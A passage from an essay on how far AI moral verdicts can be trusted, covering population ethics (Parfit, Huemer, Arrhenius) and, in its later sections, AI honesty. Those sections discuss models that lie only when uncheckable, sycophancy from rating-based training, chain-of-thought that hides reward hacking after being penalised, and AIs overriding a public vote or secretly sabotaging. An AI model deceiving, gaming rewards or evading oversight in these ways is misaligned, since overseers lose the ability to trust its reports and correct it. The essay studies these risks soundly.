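If these are the causes, developers could build moral judges from text collections that barely overlap, use raters from different moral traditions, and keep other models' writing out of the training data. The judges should also answer before they see one another's reasons.

Asking models from different companies is easier but may not be enough. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and the panel did better than any single judge. But each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Asking his models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46, so their reasoning seems to have led them to some of the same mistakes.

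Researchers can also select models by measuring their shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. This method requires questions with known answers, however, and two models that make different mistakes in chemistry could still make the same moral mistakes.

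Independence also doesn't help without accuracy. Judges who decided by flipping coins would be fully independent but right only by chance. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok was right slightly more often (93.3%) than a majority vote of all 11 models (91.5%).

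### Moral truth or shared opinion

Suppose many AIs agree that slavery is wrong. They might agree because they have recognised a moral truth, or because nearly everything they read about slavery condemns it. We would expect them to agree either way, so their agreement is weak evidence that they can recognise moral truths.

AIs couldn't have reached the insect verdict by repeating what most people think, but they could have taken a principle from human writing, such as that equal suffering always matters equally, and applied it more strictly than people do. Their agreement would then still depend on a human opinion. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found, in a small sample, that more capable models from every major provider were further from the average moral views of US adults. This gap could be moral progress, but it could equally come from whose writing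 and ratings developers use.

A better test would be to change the opinions in the training text. A model that had read thousands of pages asserting that 91 is prime could still discover that 91 is 7 times 13 if it could divide. Similarly, developers could train several models on text that consistently defends Hale's rule about marital rape, then ask them to think the rule through. As with the model trained on old texts, they would first have to remove the familiar arguments against the rule. If the models went on defending it, this would suggest that their moral views mostly follow what they read. If they rejected it as reliably as models with ordinary training do, the opinions in the text could not fully explain their views.

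They could also train a separate model on the writings of each of several traditions that had little contact with one another, and see whether the models converge on conclusions that none of those traditions held. Such convergence would be stronger evidence than agreement among today's models, though Kohli's result about step-by-step reasoning is a warning that models can converge on mistakes.

Even then, all the text would come from one species. If evolution gave people everywhere a strong preference for their own children, models trained on any human tradition might learn to approve of it. If models agreed on a conclusion that goes against such preferences, for example that distant strangers or insects matter much more than people think, their agreement would be harder to explain this way. A constructivist may see less need to separate the two explanations, because on that view people's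 shared values are part of what makes moral truths true, so models that learned them from human writing learned them from the right place. But that writing also contains prejudices that people would give up on reflection, and models can learn those too.

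## Valid arguments for moral conclusions people reject

An AI could also try to convince people by deriving its conclusion from a page of moral premises they already accept. If a proof assistant confirmed that the premises entail the conclusion, the argument wouldn't rely on the AI's word or on other AIs' agreement. But suppose nearly everyone finds the conclusion repugnant.

People might accept the conclusion because they believe the premises. Or they might reject the conclusion and infer that at least one premise is false, which logicians call modus tollens. Both responses are logically valid, and the proof assistant can't help anyone choose between them because it has shown only that nobody can consistently accept all the premises and reject the conclusion.

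The philosopher G. E. Moore defended modus tollens in lectures in 1910 and 1911. David Hume's principles about knowledge seemed to imply that nobody could know that a pencil exists. Moore, who was surer of his pencil than of Hume's principles, answered that he did know the pencil existed, so at least one of the principles was false. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) argues similarly that people know that things move, even if they can't find the mistake in Zeno's arguments that nothing does.

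The same response is clearly right for some moral arguments. If someone derived the conclusion that it is fine to torture children for fun, we should decide that a premise is false, even if we don't yet know which one. The right response is less clear when the conclusion is only very hard to believe and the premises are hard to doubt.

### Parfit's mere addition argument

The best-known case is the repugnant conclusion, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. The conclusion is that for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, even though everyone in it had a life barely worth living. Parfit suggested that the only good things in such lives might be muzak and potatoes.

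His argument compares several possible worlds. A Pomona College (2021) lecture handout gives them these numbers, with 1.0 as a very good life and 0 as a life no better than nothing:

| World | People and quality of life | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| A+ | 100 people at 1.0 and 100 others at 0.4 | 140 | 0.7 |
| Divided B | two separate groups of 100 people at 0.8 | 160 | 0.8 |
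| B | 200 people at 0.8 | 160 | 0.8 |

The argument then goes as follows:

1. A+ is not worse than A. The extra people have lives worth living, and their existence harms nobody.
2. Divided B is better than A+, because it has a higher total, a higher average and more equality.
3. B is as good as Divided B, since the only difference is that the two groups have merged.
4. So B is better than A+.
5. So B is better than A.

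The same steps can be repeated from B. Adding 200 people at 0.32 and then leveling everyone to 0.64 produces 400 people at 0.64, which the same reasoning implies is better still. Each round doubles the population and lowers the quality of life by a fifth. After 20 rounds there are about 105 million people at roughly 0.01.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* notes that step 5 follows only if every pair of populations is comparable. If A and A+ are too different to compare, A+ could be "not worse" than A without being at least as good.

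Huemer closes the gap by making the original people slightly better off as well. His world A has a million people at level 100. In A+ the same people are at 101, and there are 99 million more at level 1. In Z all 100 million are at level 3. He needs three premises:

- **Benign addition:** if we make everyone in a world better off and add people with worthwhile lives, the result is better.
- **Non-anti-egalitarianism:** if two worlds contain the same people, and one has a higher total, a higher average and more equality, that one is better.
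- **Transitivity:** if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z.

A+ is better than A by benign addition, and Z is better than A+ by non-anti-egalitarianism, so Z is better than A by transitivity. Huemer restricts the argument to the value that comes from people's well-being. A proof assistant would accept a formal version only a few lines long.

### Rejecting a premise

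Most philosophers seem to find the Repugnant Conclusion unacceptable, according to *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) proposed rejecting an argument like Huemer's if denying one of its premises is less implausible than accepting its conclusion.

He applied the rule to a similar argument that ends with everyone at level 2. That world, he wrote, would have no art, science, deep love or friendship. He thought this loss could make it worse than an unequal world in which some people still had the best things in life, even though total well-being and equality had both increased. So he denied non-anti-egalitarianism. Huemer objects that this view gives too much weight to the best things in life, since it implies that letting a few people hear Mozart might matter more than food and medical care for millions.

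Parfit had more trouble with an argument that takes small steps. It starts with people whose well-being is at level 100. The first step raises them to 101 and adds a million times as many people at 95. The second step puts everyone at 99, so the best-off lose only two points while almost everyone gains four. If the result is better than the original world, we can repeat the process until everyone's life is barely worth living.

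Parfit replied that the world at 99 is not better than the unequal one. He thought the two were "imprecisely equally good", because there is no exact scale for comparing a loss in the best lives with a gain in the others. Similarly, a doctor's life might be neither better nor worse than a fairly successful writer's. That could still be true if the writer were slightly more successful, even though the writer's life would then be better than before. Parfit admitted that his reply was not plausible in itself, but he found it much easier to believe than the repugnant conclusion.

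### Accepting the conclusion

Huemer thinks the conclusion is true and calls it one of the few genuine theorems of ethics. He argues that several biases make it look false. People imagine living in each world and prefer A, although the question is which world is better overall. They can't picture the difference between a million lives and a billion. They also underestimate how small amounts add up. Most people would guess that a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, if it could be folded in half 50 times, would end up less than a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles thick. People can also easily mistake a slightly good life for a slightly bad one.

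Parfit answered the point about large numbers by arguing that even if people can't imagine a billion lives, they can understand the claim that no number of barely worthwhile lives would be enough, and that this is the claim they believe. His reply is fair, but it doesn't show that the belief came from anything more reliable than a failure of imagination.

People who reject the conclusion also need another way to rank populations, and the obvious ones are no better. Suppose we rank them by average welfare. If ten people are at level 100, adding one person at −1, whose life is worse than nothing, lowers the average to 90.8. Adding ten people at level 1, whose lives are worth living, lowers it to 50.5. This ranking therefore implies that it is better to add the unhappy person, which Arrhenius (2000) calls the Sadistic Conclusion in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*.

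Or suppose that a life makes the world better only if it is above level 10, and worse if it is below. A life at level 3, which is worth living, then counts as −7, and a life of torment at −100 counts as −110. A world of 16 million people at level 3 would score −112 million and a world of one million people at −100 would score −110 million, so the world of torment would be better.

### What Arrhenius proved

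The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that no ranking avoids all such trouble. One of them, from Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, uses five conditions, which in slightly simplified form are:

1. **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, everyone in the first is equally well off, and each of them is better off than anyone in the second, then the first is better.
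2. **General non-extreme priority.** There is some number of people such that giving them all excellent lives, instead of lives barely worth living, is at least as good as making one other person slightly better off.
3. **Non-elitism.** Lowering one person's welfare slightly is acceptable if it raises enough worse-off people to that person's new level.
4. **Weak non-sadism.** There is some number of people with bad lives such that adding them is never better than adding people with lives worth living, however many.
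5. **Weak quality addition.** Whatever population already exists, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible ones such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of lives barely worth living.

No ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions. Roughly, Arrhenius constructs a sequence of five populations. Four of the conditions each imply that one population is at least as good as the next, and egalitarian dominance implies that the last is better than the first. Each population would then be better than itself, which is impossible.

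The theorem is a problem even for Huemer. The fifth condition allows the repugnant conclusion but rules out a worse one, which Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. A million people at welfare level 100 have a total welfare of 100 million. A million people at −100 and 201 million at level 1 have a total of 101 million. Anyone who ranks populations by total welfare, as Huemer suggests, has to prefer the second population, in which a million people are in torment.

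Arrhenius concludes that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false. The false claim could instead be one of the theorem's background assumptions. The theorem assumes transitivity, though he argues that giving it up doesn't help much, because similar theorems about what people ought to choose don't need it and lead to situations in which every available act is wrong. The theorem also assumes that a finite series of slight losses can lead from an excellent life to one barely worth living, and someone who denies this can satisfy all five conditions.

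A person who uses modus tollens on Huemer's argument avoids the repugnant conclusion, but she still has to give up a premise that looks just as obvious as the falsity of that conclusion, and the theorem doesn't determine which one.

*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) took a more cautious position than either Parfit or Huemer. Its 29 co-authors agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that avoiding the conclusion should no longer be the main goal of population ethics research. They did not say that the conclusion is true. Some of them think it is, others think "a life worth living" is too unclear for the question to have an answer, and others point out that such enormous populations may never be possible.

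Critics in an online discussion complained that the statement contained little argument and amounted to an appeal to authority. One asked how anyone could know that there weren't 30 equally prominent people on the other side. Spears (2021), a co-author, replied that the statement takes a substantive position and that joint statements are common in other fields. The statement is good evidence that experts no longer agree that the conclusion is absurd, though the critics are right that 29 signatures are not a survey. Someone who rejected the conclusion mainly because everyone else did should now be less confident.

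### What people learn from a valid argument

Simple arithmetic shows when a proof should change someone's mind about its conclusion and when it should change her mind about its premises. Suppose Maria is 87% sure of each of Huemer's three premises. If they are independent, she should be about 66% sure that all three are true. She gives the repugnant conclusion a 5% chance and has never noticed that the premises bear on it, so we can treat them and the conclusion as independent too. Out of 1,000 equally likely possibilities, we then have:

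| | Conclusion true | Conclusion false |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | 33 | 627 |
| Some premise false | 17 | 323 |

Now a proof assistant confirms that the premises entail the conclusion. This rules out the 627 possibilities in which the premises are all true and the conclusion is false, leaving 373. The proof should mainly lower her confidence in the premises, from 66% to about 9%, because they are all true in only 33 of the remaining possibilities. The conclusion is true in 50 of them, so her confidence in it should rise only from 5% to about 13%.

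She may not be able to say which premise is false. Her confidence in each one falls only from 87% to about 65%, so she still thinks each is probably true, but not that all three are. If she had started out 99%, 95% and 70% sure of the premises, which also comes to about 66% for all three together, the figures would fall to about 97%, 87% and 20%, with most of the doubt going to the premise she was least sure of.

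A mathematical conjecture is different because mathematicians are so sure of the axioms. Suppose they are 99.9% sure of them and 50% sure of the conjecture. Out of 2,000 possibilities, the axioms are true in 1,998, and the conjecture is false in 999 of those. A proof rules out these 999, leaving 1,001. The conjecture is true in 1,000 of them, so confidence rises from 50% to about 99.9%. Even if they had given the conjecture only a 1% chance, a proof would raise this to about 91%.

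Roughly, a proof makes its conclusion credible if the probability of the conclusion was already higher than the probability that some premise is false. Moral premises are seldom certain enough for this when the conclusion is shocking. If people were 66% sure of the premises of the AI's argument about insect farming and gave its conclusion a 1% chance, a flawless proof would raise that chance to only about 3%. A proof could add much more to the probability of a moral conclusion that people already found fairly plausible.

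### Two paradoxes in mathematics

Mathematicians have used modus tollens on their own axioms. In the late 19th century, several of them assumed that any condition defines a set, as being an even number defines the set of all even numbers. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Mathematicians rejected the contradiction and gave up the assumption, however obvious it had seemed. They replaced it with axioms that only allow a condition to pick out members of a set that already exists.

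Mathematicians responded differently to a surprising consequence of the axiom of choice, which says that for any collection of non-empty sets, even an infinite one, there is a way to choose one member from each. In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used the axiom to prove that one can divide a solid ball into a finite number of pieces and reassemble them, just by moving and turning them, into two balls, each as large as the original. Someone could reasonably have used modus tollens here too, and some mathematicians did take the theorem as a reason to doubt the axiom.

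Most mathematicians kept the axiom of choice. Many useful theorems depend on it, and in 1938 Kurt Gödel proved that it can't introduce a contradiction if the other standard axioms don't already contain one. Mathematicians could also explain why the Banach–Tarski theorem seems absurd. We expect the total volume to stay the same when we rearrange the pieces of a ball, but some of these pieces are so intricate that their volume can't be defined. One of Lean's three standard axioms is a form of the axiom of choice, so the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis relies on it too.

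Mathematicians' confidence in their axioms is only part of the contrast with ethics. The axiom of choice was controversial when Banach and Tarski used it, and it survived partly because it was useful elsewhere in mathematics. Their result seems strange until we learn that the pieces have no defined volume, and Huemer tries to explain away the repugnance of his conclusion in a similar way, by citing biases that affect our intuition. But mathematicians can prove this about the pieces, whereas Huemer can show only that our intuition might be mistaken.

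Mathematicians who still doubt the axiom can also work both with and without it, noting which theorems depend on it. But a government that has to decide whether to encourage population growth can't act on two incompatible rankings at once.

### When rejecting a premise is prejudice

The calculation takes Maria's initial confidence as given, so it would also support people whose confidence was unjustified. Suppose someone in 1750 had argued to an English lawyer that sex without consent is rape, that a woman can refuse consent on any occasion, and that marriage doesn't change this, so a husband can rape his wife. If the lawyer had been nearly certain the conclusion was false, he would have rejected a premise, as Moore did, and the same calculation would have supported him.

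Huemer suggests tests for whether to give up an intuition. We have reason to doubt it if it conflicts with other firm and widely shared intuitions, if a known bias could have produced it, if several independent arguments count against it, or if no good theory explains why it would be true. The lawyer's intuition does badly on these tests because it conflicted with what he believed about consent outside marriage and it suited husbands. The belief that torturing children for fun is wrong does very well, and the belief that the repugnant conclusion is false falls in between.

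It also matters whether someone has a reason to doubt the premise other than the conclusion it leads to. Parfit had such a reason when he argued that a world without art or friendship has lost something important. His reason was weaker when he denied that a two-point loss for a few could be worth a four-point gain for nearly everyone. Zuber and colleagues report that late in his career Parfit called his earlier reasoning a "mistake" and held that people can't reject strong arguments "merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible". This need not contradict his 2016 rule, which also requires a plausible way to reject a premise.

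### Whether AIs should replace humanity

A current dispute about AI turns on the same choice. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warned that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of happy machines. The reasoning he fears, from Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, is roughly this:

1. Only well-being matters, and equal amounts matter equally, whoever has them.
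2. AIs could have well-being, and could have far more of it than humans.
3. So the best future might be one in which AIs replace humans.

Hendrycks rejects the first premise because it leads to this conclusion. He would replace it with a theory called Eigenism, which weights each person's concern for others by how closely connected they are. Other people accept the conclusion. Hendrycks cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that one in ten people working in AI would accept human extinction because they expect AIs to be morally better than us. Hendrycks also worries about utilitarians who don't want extinction but would accept some risk of it. For example, these utilitarians might release AIs that could take over, even if the public had voted to keep humans in control, because they thought AIs would make better decisions.

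In an online discussion, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, one commenter complained that Hendrycks simply assumes that impartial utilitarianism is wrong because he and others dislike its conclusion. Slave owners, the commenter argued, would also have disliked its conclusion that they should free their slaves. The commenter also thought that a utilitarian could reject the second premise, since AIs might have no well-being or might suffer. Another argued that Eigenism has repugnant implications of its own, since people may feel more connected to others of their own sex or race. A table in the paper on Eigenism apparently gives the family dog about 75% as much weight as all strangers from other cultures combined.

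The comparison with slavery is a good objection to anyone who rejects impartiality because its results are unwelcome. Humans are also an interested party in deciding whether to replace humans. But the first premise combines two claims, and an opponent of replacement has to reject only one of them. The case against slavery relies on the claim that everyone's well-being matters equally, but not on the claim that only well-being matters. Many philosophers already rejected the second claim because it permits killing one person to benefit others. Using modus tollens against the second claim is therefore reasonable, but using it to justify caring less about strangers is much less so.

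### When the AI also vouches for the premises

An AI might report both that its argument's premises entail the conclusion and that they are all true. Suppose it does this for Huemer's argument, and that it misjudges such premises 10% of the time, whether they are all true or not. Of Maria's 373 remaining possibilities, it would endorse the premises in about 30 of the 33 where they are all true and in 34 of the 340 where at least one is false. Her confidence in the repugnant conclusion should then rise from 13% to about 49%. If the AI were wrong only 1% of the time, her confidence should rise to about 91%.

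Most of this increase depends on the AI's reliability about moral premises, which a proof assistant can't check. The AI is also likely to be less reliable than usual about these premises, because people already find them plausible. An AI that learned its moral views from human writing might endorse them whether or not they are true. If it would endorse every true set of premises but also 80% of false sets, its endorsement would raise Maria's confidence in the conclusion only from 13% to about 15%.

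Maria would learn more if the AI had considered the conclusion as carefully as the premises. An AI that judged each premise separately could make the same mistake people made before they noticed what the premises implied. If the AI knew about the repugnant conclusion and Arrhenius's theorem, and could explain which intuitions it had given up and why, she could at least see whether it had a reason to trust the premises more than the intuition against the conclusion.

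She should also ask how the AI found the argument. If three independent premises are each 87% likely to be true, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one is false. An AI that searched thousands of such sets of premises could probably find one that entails almost any conclusion its developers asked it to defend. The proof would be valid whichever conclusion they chose, so she would need to know whether the AI had searched equally hard for an argument against the conclusion.

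## The honesty of the source and the step from belief to action

A liar who gives a reason you can check can be a better source than an honest expert who gives none. Suppose a notorious liar tells you that 1,000,009 is not prime because it is 293 times 3,413. You can multiply the two numbers and see that he is right. Leonhard Euler, who was honest and a genius, once listed the same number as prime by mistake.

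Lean's kernel can check proofs that are too long to check by hand, so people don't have to trust whoever produced them. Moral claims have no equivalent of the kernel. Unless people can check an AI's moral claim themselves, they have to rely on the AI's competence and sincerity. A convincing argument is weak evidence for the claim, because AI can be very persuasive.

### Mistaken, insincere or trained to please

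An AI that reports that insect farming is worse than any current war could be wrong in good faith. In that case, it tried to answer correctly but weighed something badly or picked up a false principle from its training text. Error rates on test questions measure this kind of failure, at least roughly.

An AI's score on checkable questions does not show whether it is sincere. The AI may report a moral conclusion different from the one it reached because doing so serves some other goal, such as freeing the land and electricity that insect farms use. An AI that plans to lie only when nobody can catch it has good reason to answer the checkable questions correctly, so it would get 990 out of 1,000 right, just as an honest AI would.

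Even a small chance that the AI is lying makes its endorsement much weaker evidence. In the earlier calculation, an honest AI that errs on 1% of questions raised the chance that the insect verdict is true from 1% to 50%. If there is a 10% chance that the AI is a liar who would endorse the verdict whether or not it is true, its endorsement raises that chance to only about 8%. If the chance of a liar is 1%, the figure is about 33%. Asking more test questions wouldn't help, because the liar would pass those too.

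Carlsmith describes a related problem for AI safety in general. An AI's good motivations have to carry over from safe situations to dangerous ones on the first try that matters. If nobody can confirm an AI's moral verdict, people might not find out afterwards whether its good motivations carried over.

An AI can learn to tell people what they want to hear without deciding to lie, if its training rewards the answers that people rate highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users, and traced the problem partly to training on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An AI that flatters people would do very well on the 1,000 moral questions, because the people who mark the test approve of answers that match their own.

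Hardly anyone wants to hear that insect farming is worse than war, so an AI's saying so is some evidence that it is not just flattering its users. But the people who rate its answers in training might reward ones that sound brave or compassionate, and an answer that users dislike can still please the AI's developer.

### Why written reasoning is not a check

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may not show whether a verdict was sincere. For *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic slipped hints about the answers into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

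Models can also produce reasons for contradictory answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy 2025) reports that some models, when asked separately "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", systematically answered yes to both or no to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. The rate was as high as 13% for one model but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first. Preliminary evidence suggested that the models leaned towards yes or no and then found arguments to fit. Better models evidently do this much less, at least when the questions are simple enough for the contradiction to be obvious.

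Training can make written reasoning less informative. Models sometimes take shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In one small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the result in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

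- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent.
- The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who only read the reasoning would have thought the model was cheating much less. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

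The run was not part of any production model, but Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the written reasoning). It warns that if developers use the affected models to start off the reasoning of later ones, the later models could partly inherit the habit of hiding their thinking.

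The same thing could happen with moral reasoning. Suppose developers notice that an AI writes "the raters will like this answer" before giving its moral verdicts, and they penalise it for writing this. The AI might stop choosing answers to please the raters, or it might just stop writing down that reason. Either way, its reasoning would now read like a careful philosopher's, and readers could not tell from it what had produced the verdict.

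An argument can be good even if it played no part in producing the conclusion. People could assess a one-page moral argument from familiar premises without asking whether the AI was sincere, just as the kernel can check the Riemann proof whether or not it resembles the way Claude found it. But with the insect argument, they could only treat the written reasons as a sign that the AI had thought carefully, and the reasons would have to be an honest record of its thinking to serve as that sign.

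### Giving a claim weight without believing it

People who doubt the AI's verdict may still have good reason to act on it. Someone who is 95% sure that a mushroom is edible believes that it is, but she shouldn't eat it, because she could die if she is wrong and would lose very little by skipping it.

William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord extend this kind of reasoning to ethics in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). They recommend a weighted average when someone is unsure which moral view is right and the views allow her to compare how much is at stake under each. She multiplies each option's value according to each view by her confidence in that view, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total.

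Suppose that a minister, after allowing for the AI's possible errors and dishonesty, gives a 20% chance to its claim that insect farming is gravely wrong. She can carry on as before, pause the building of new farms for a year, or close every farm for good and destroy the breeding stock. The numbers below are invented, and measure how much better or worse each option is than carrying on:

| Option | If the claim is true (20%) | If it is false (80%) | Weighted average |
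|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause new farms | +20 | −2 | +2.4 |
| Close all farms permanently | +100 | −50 | −20 |

The minister should order the pause even though she thinks the claim is probably false. She should not close the farms, although that would be the best option if the claim were true. With these numbers, a pause is worthwhile once the claim has about a 9% chance of being true, and closure once it has about a 33% chance.

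A pause also gives her time to learn more. Suppose a year's research on insect pain and on the AI's honesty has a one-in-four chance of raising her confidence in the claim to 60%, and would otherwise lower it to about 7%. At 60%, closing the farms would have an average value of +40, so being able to close them later, if the research supports it, is worth about +10 now. She would lose this option by closing them immediately, because she could not undo the closure.

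The numbers in the second column are the hardest to fill in. If the AI's claim is about suffering, the minister can roughly estimate what is at stake. But if the claim rests on a concept she can't form, she has no idea how wrong insect farming would be, and would have to get that number from the AI too.

### When the claimed stakes are enormous

This leaves her open to a serious objection. Suppose the AI reports that closing the farms would be worth +1,000,000 instead of +100. Even if she gave this claim only a 0.01% chance, the weighted average for closure would be about +50, so she ought to close them. An AI could get people to do almost anything by naming a large enough number, however unbelievable its claim.

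MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call this the problem of fanaticism. They point out that it also arises for uncertainty about ordinary facts, as when a stranger promises you an enormous reward in exchange for your wallet. So the problem gives no special reason to ignore moral uncertainty. This is a fair defence of their theory, but it doesn't settle what the minister should do.

She could reply that bigger claims deserve less confidence, since a dishonest AI can name any figure it likes. That works only if her confidence should fall at least as fast as the stakes rise, so that she becomes at least ten times less confident when the AI multiplies the stakes by ten, and nothing guarantees this. She could also reply that closing the farms might be an equally large moral disaster for reasons nobody has thought of. If she has no more reason to expect that disaster than the one the AI describes, the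 two roughly cancel out. But the AI's word may be a reason, however slight, to think the one it describes is more likely.

The most sensible policy may be not to rely on an unchecked source for both the claim and the stakes. The minister could use her own estimate of the stakes where she has one. Where she doesn't, she could take only minor, reversible precautions on the AI's word. Without some such limit, whoever controlled the AI could control her. The drawback is that she would do too little if the AI were honest and right about an enormous wrong.

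### Being right and being in charge

Even if the minister were certain that the AI was right, she would need a further justification for imposing its verdict on other people. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that there may be truths about what a society should do, and that some people know them better than others. He denies that this knowledge gives them a right to rule, and replies to anyone who thinks it does, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietitian, for example, may know what you should have for dinner but has no right to order you to eat it.

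Estlund holds that political authority needs a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view, which roughly means all reasonable ones. Reasonable people disagree about who the moral experts are, so no group can claim authority on the ground that it knows best. An AI whose arguments nobody can follow seems to have an even weaker claim to authority.

Someone might object that governments stop people from torturing dogs whether or not the torturers accept the reason, so farmers shouldn't have a veto if crickets are suffering terribly. Estlund can answer that a dog torturer's objection is not reasonable. But the farmer in the earlier example, who lost her living for reasons that no human could explain, has a reasonable objection even if the verdict is true.

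A legislature could debate how much weight to give the AI's advice and then vote for the pause. The authority to impose the pause would come from that vote, and a later vote could reverse it. The minister doesn't need a vote to stop eating crickets herself. So Estlund's point limits what people may do to others because of an AI's verdict, but it is no reason to think the verdict is false.

Some people talk about AI as if it had more authority than this. After Pope Leo XIV warned in an encyclical against treating AI as God, a founder of AGI House, a shared home for software developers, told a reporter that AI "displaces God". The bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick responded in The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?* by applying to AI a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*, which is whether good things are good because God chooses them or God chooses them because they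 are good. Kaebnick thinks the question doesn't apply to AI, because nothing would become good just because an AI chose it, and it is easy to imagine an AI choosing something bad. He concludes that "blind acceptance is dangerous", and contrasts it with regulation and understanding.

He is surely right that an AI's choice can't make something good. Lean's acceptance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't make the hypothesis true either, but it would be excellent evidence that it is true. An AI's moral verdict could also be evidence, though much weaker, and giving it some weight for that reason would not be blind acceptance.

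Plato's question is also more relevant to how developers train AI than Kaebnick allows. When raters score a model's moral answers, an answer counts as good because they approve of it. They may approve because it is right, but training rewards the answer either way.

### What developers want from an AI that sees further

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes the character and values it wants the model to have. Anthropic hopes that if Claude comes to see further than people do, Claude will help them see further too through legitimate dialogue and argument, which includes sharing evidence and giving good reasons but not exploiting people's psychological weaknesses. It also wants Claude to treat any conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share as a strong sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, however compelling the reasoning seems.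 Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in what it thinks is wrong, but it should not undermine human oversight.

An AI that followed this guidance could report the insect verdict and decline to help design a cricket farm, but it would not secretly sabotage one. It would also doubt the verdict. A drawback of this caution is that in 1750, an AI with the same guidance would have had to doubt its own objection to Hale's rule about marital rape. It could still have argued against the rule, and people could have followed the argument. With the insect verdict, an AI could share evidence about insect brains, but it would have no legitimate argument to offer for the steps that people can't follow.

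An AI that has learned from this guidance to distrust shocking conclusions will rarely report one, so its silence about insect farms would be poor evidence that they are acceptable.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that OpenAI wants models to use good judgment where their instructions run out, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". Faithfulness to human intent is the foundational value. Another is human agency, which models support by strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty.

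On these values, an AI should tell the minister how unsure it is about insects and leave the decision to her. It should not overstate its confidence to get the farms closed, even if it thinks closing them would be best. But it is less clear how an AI should help her understand a conclusion that no human can understand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

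*OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully meet the new version of its Model Spec, and that it is exploring new training methods. Asking a model whether it shares the values in either company's document would not show whether the training had worked, because a model that had only learned to please its developer would also say yes.
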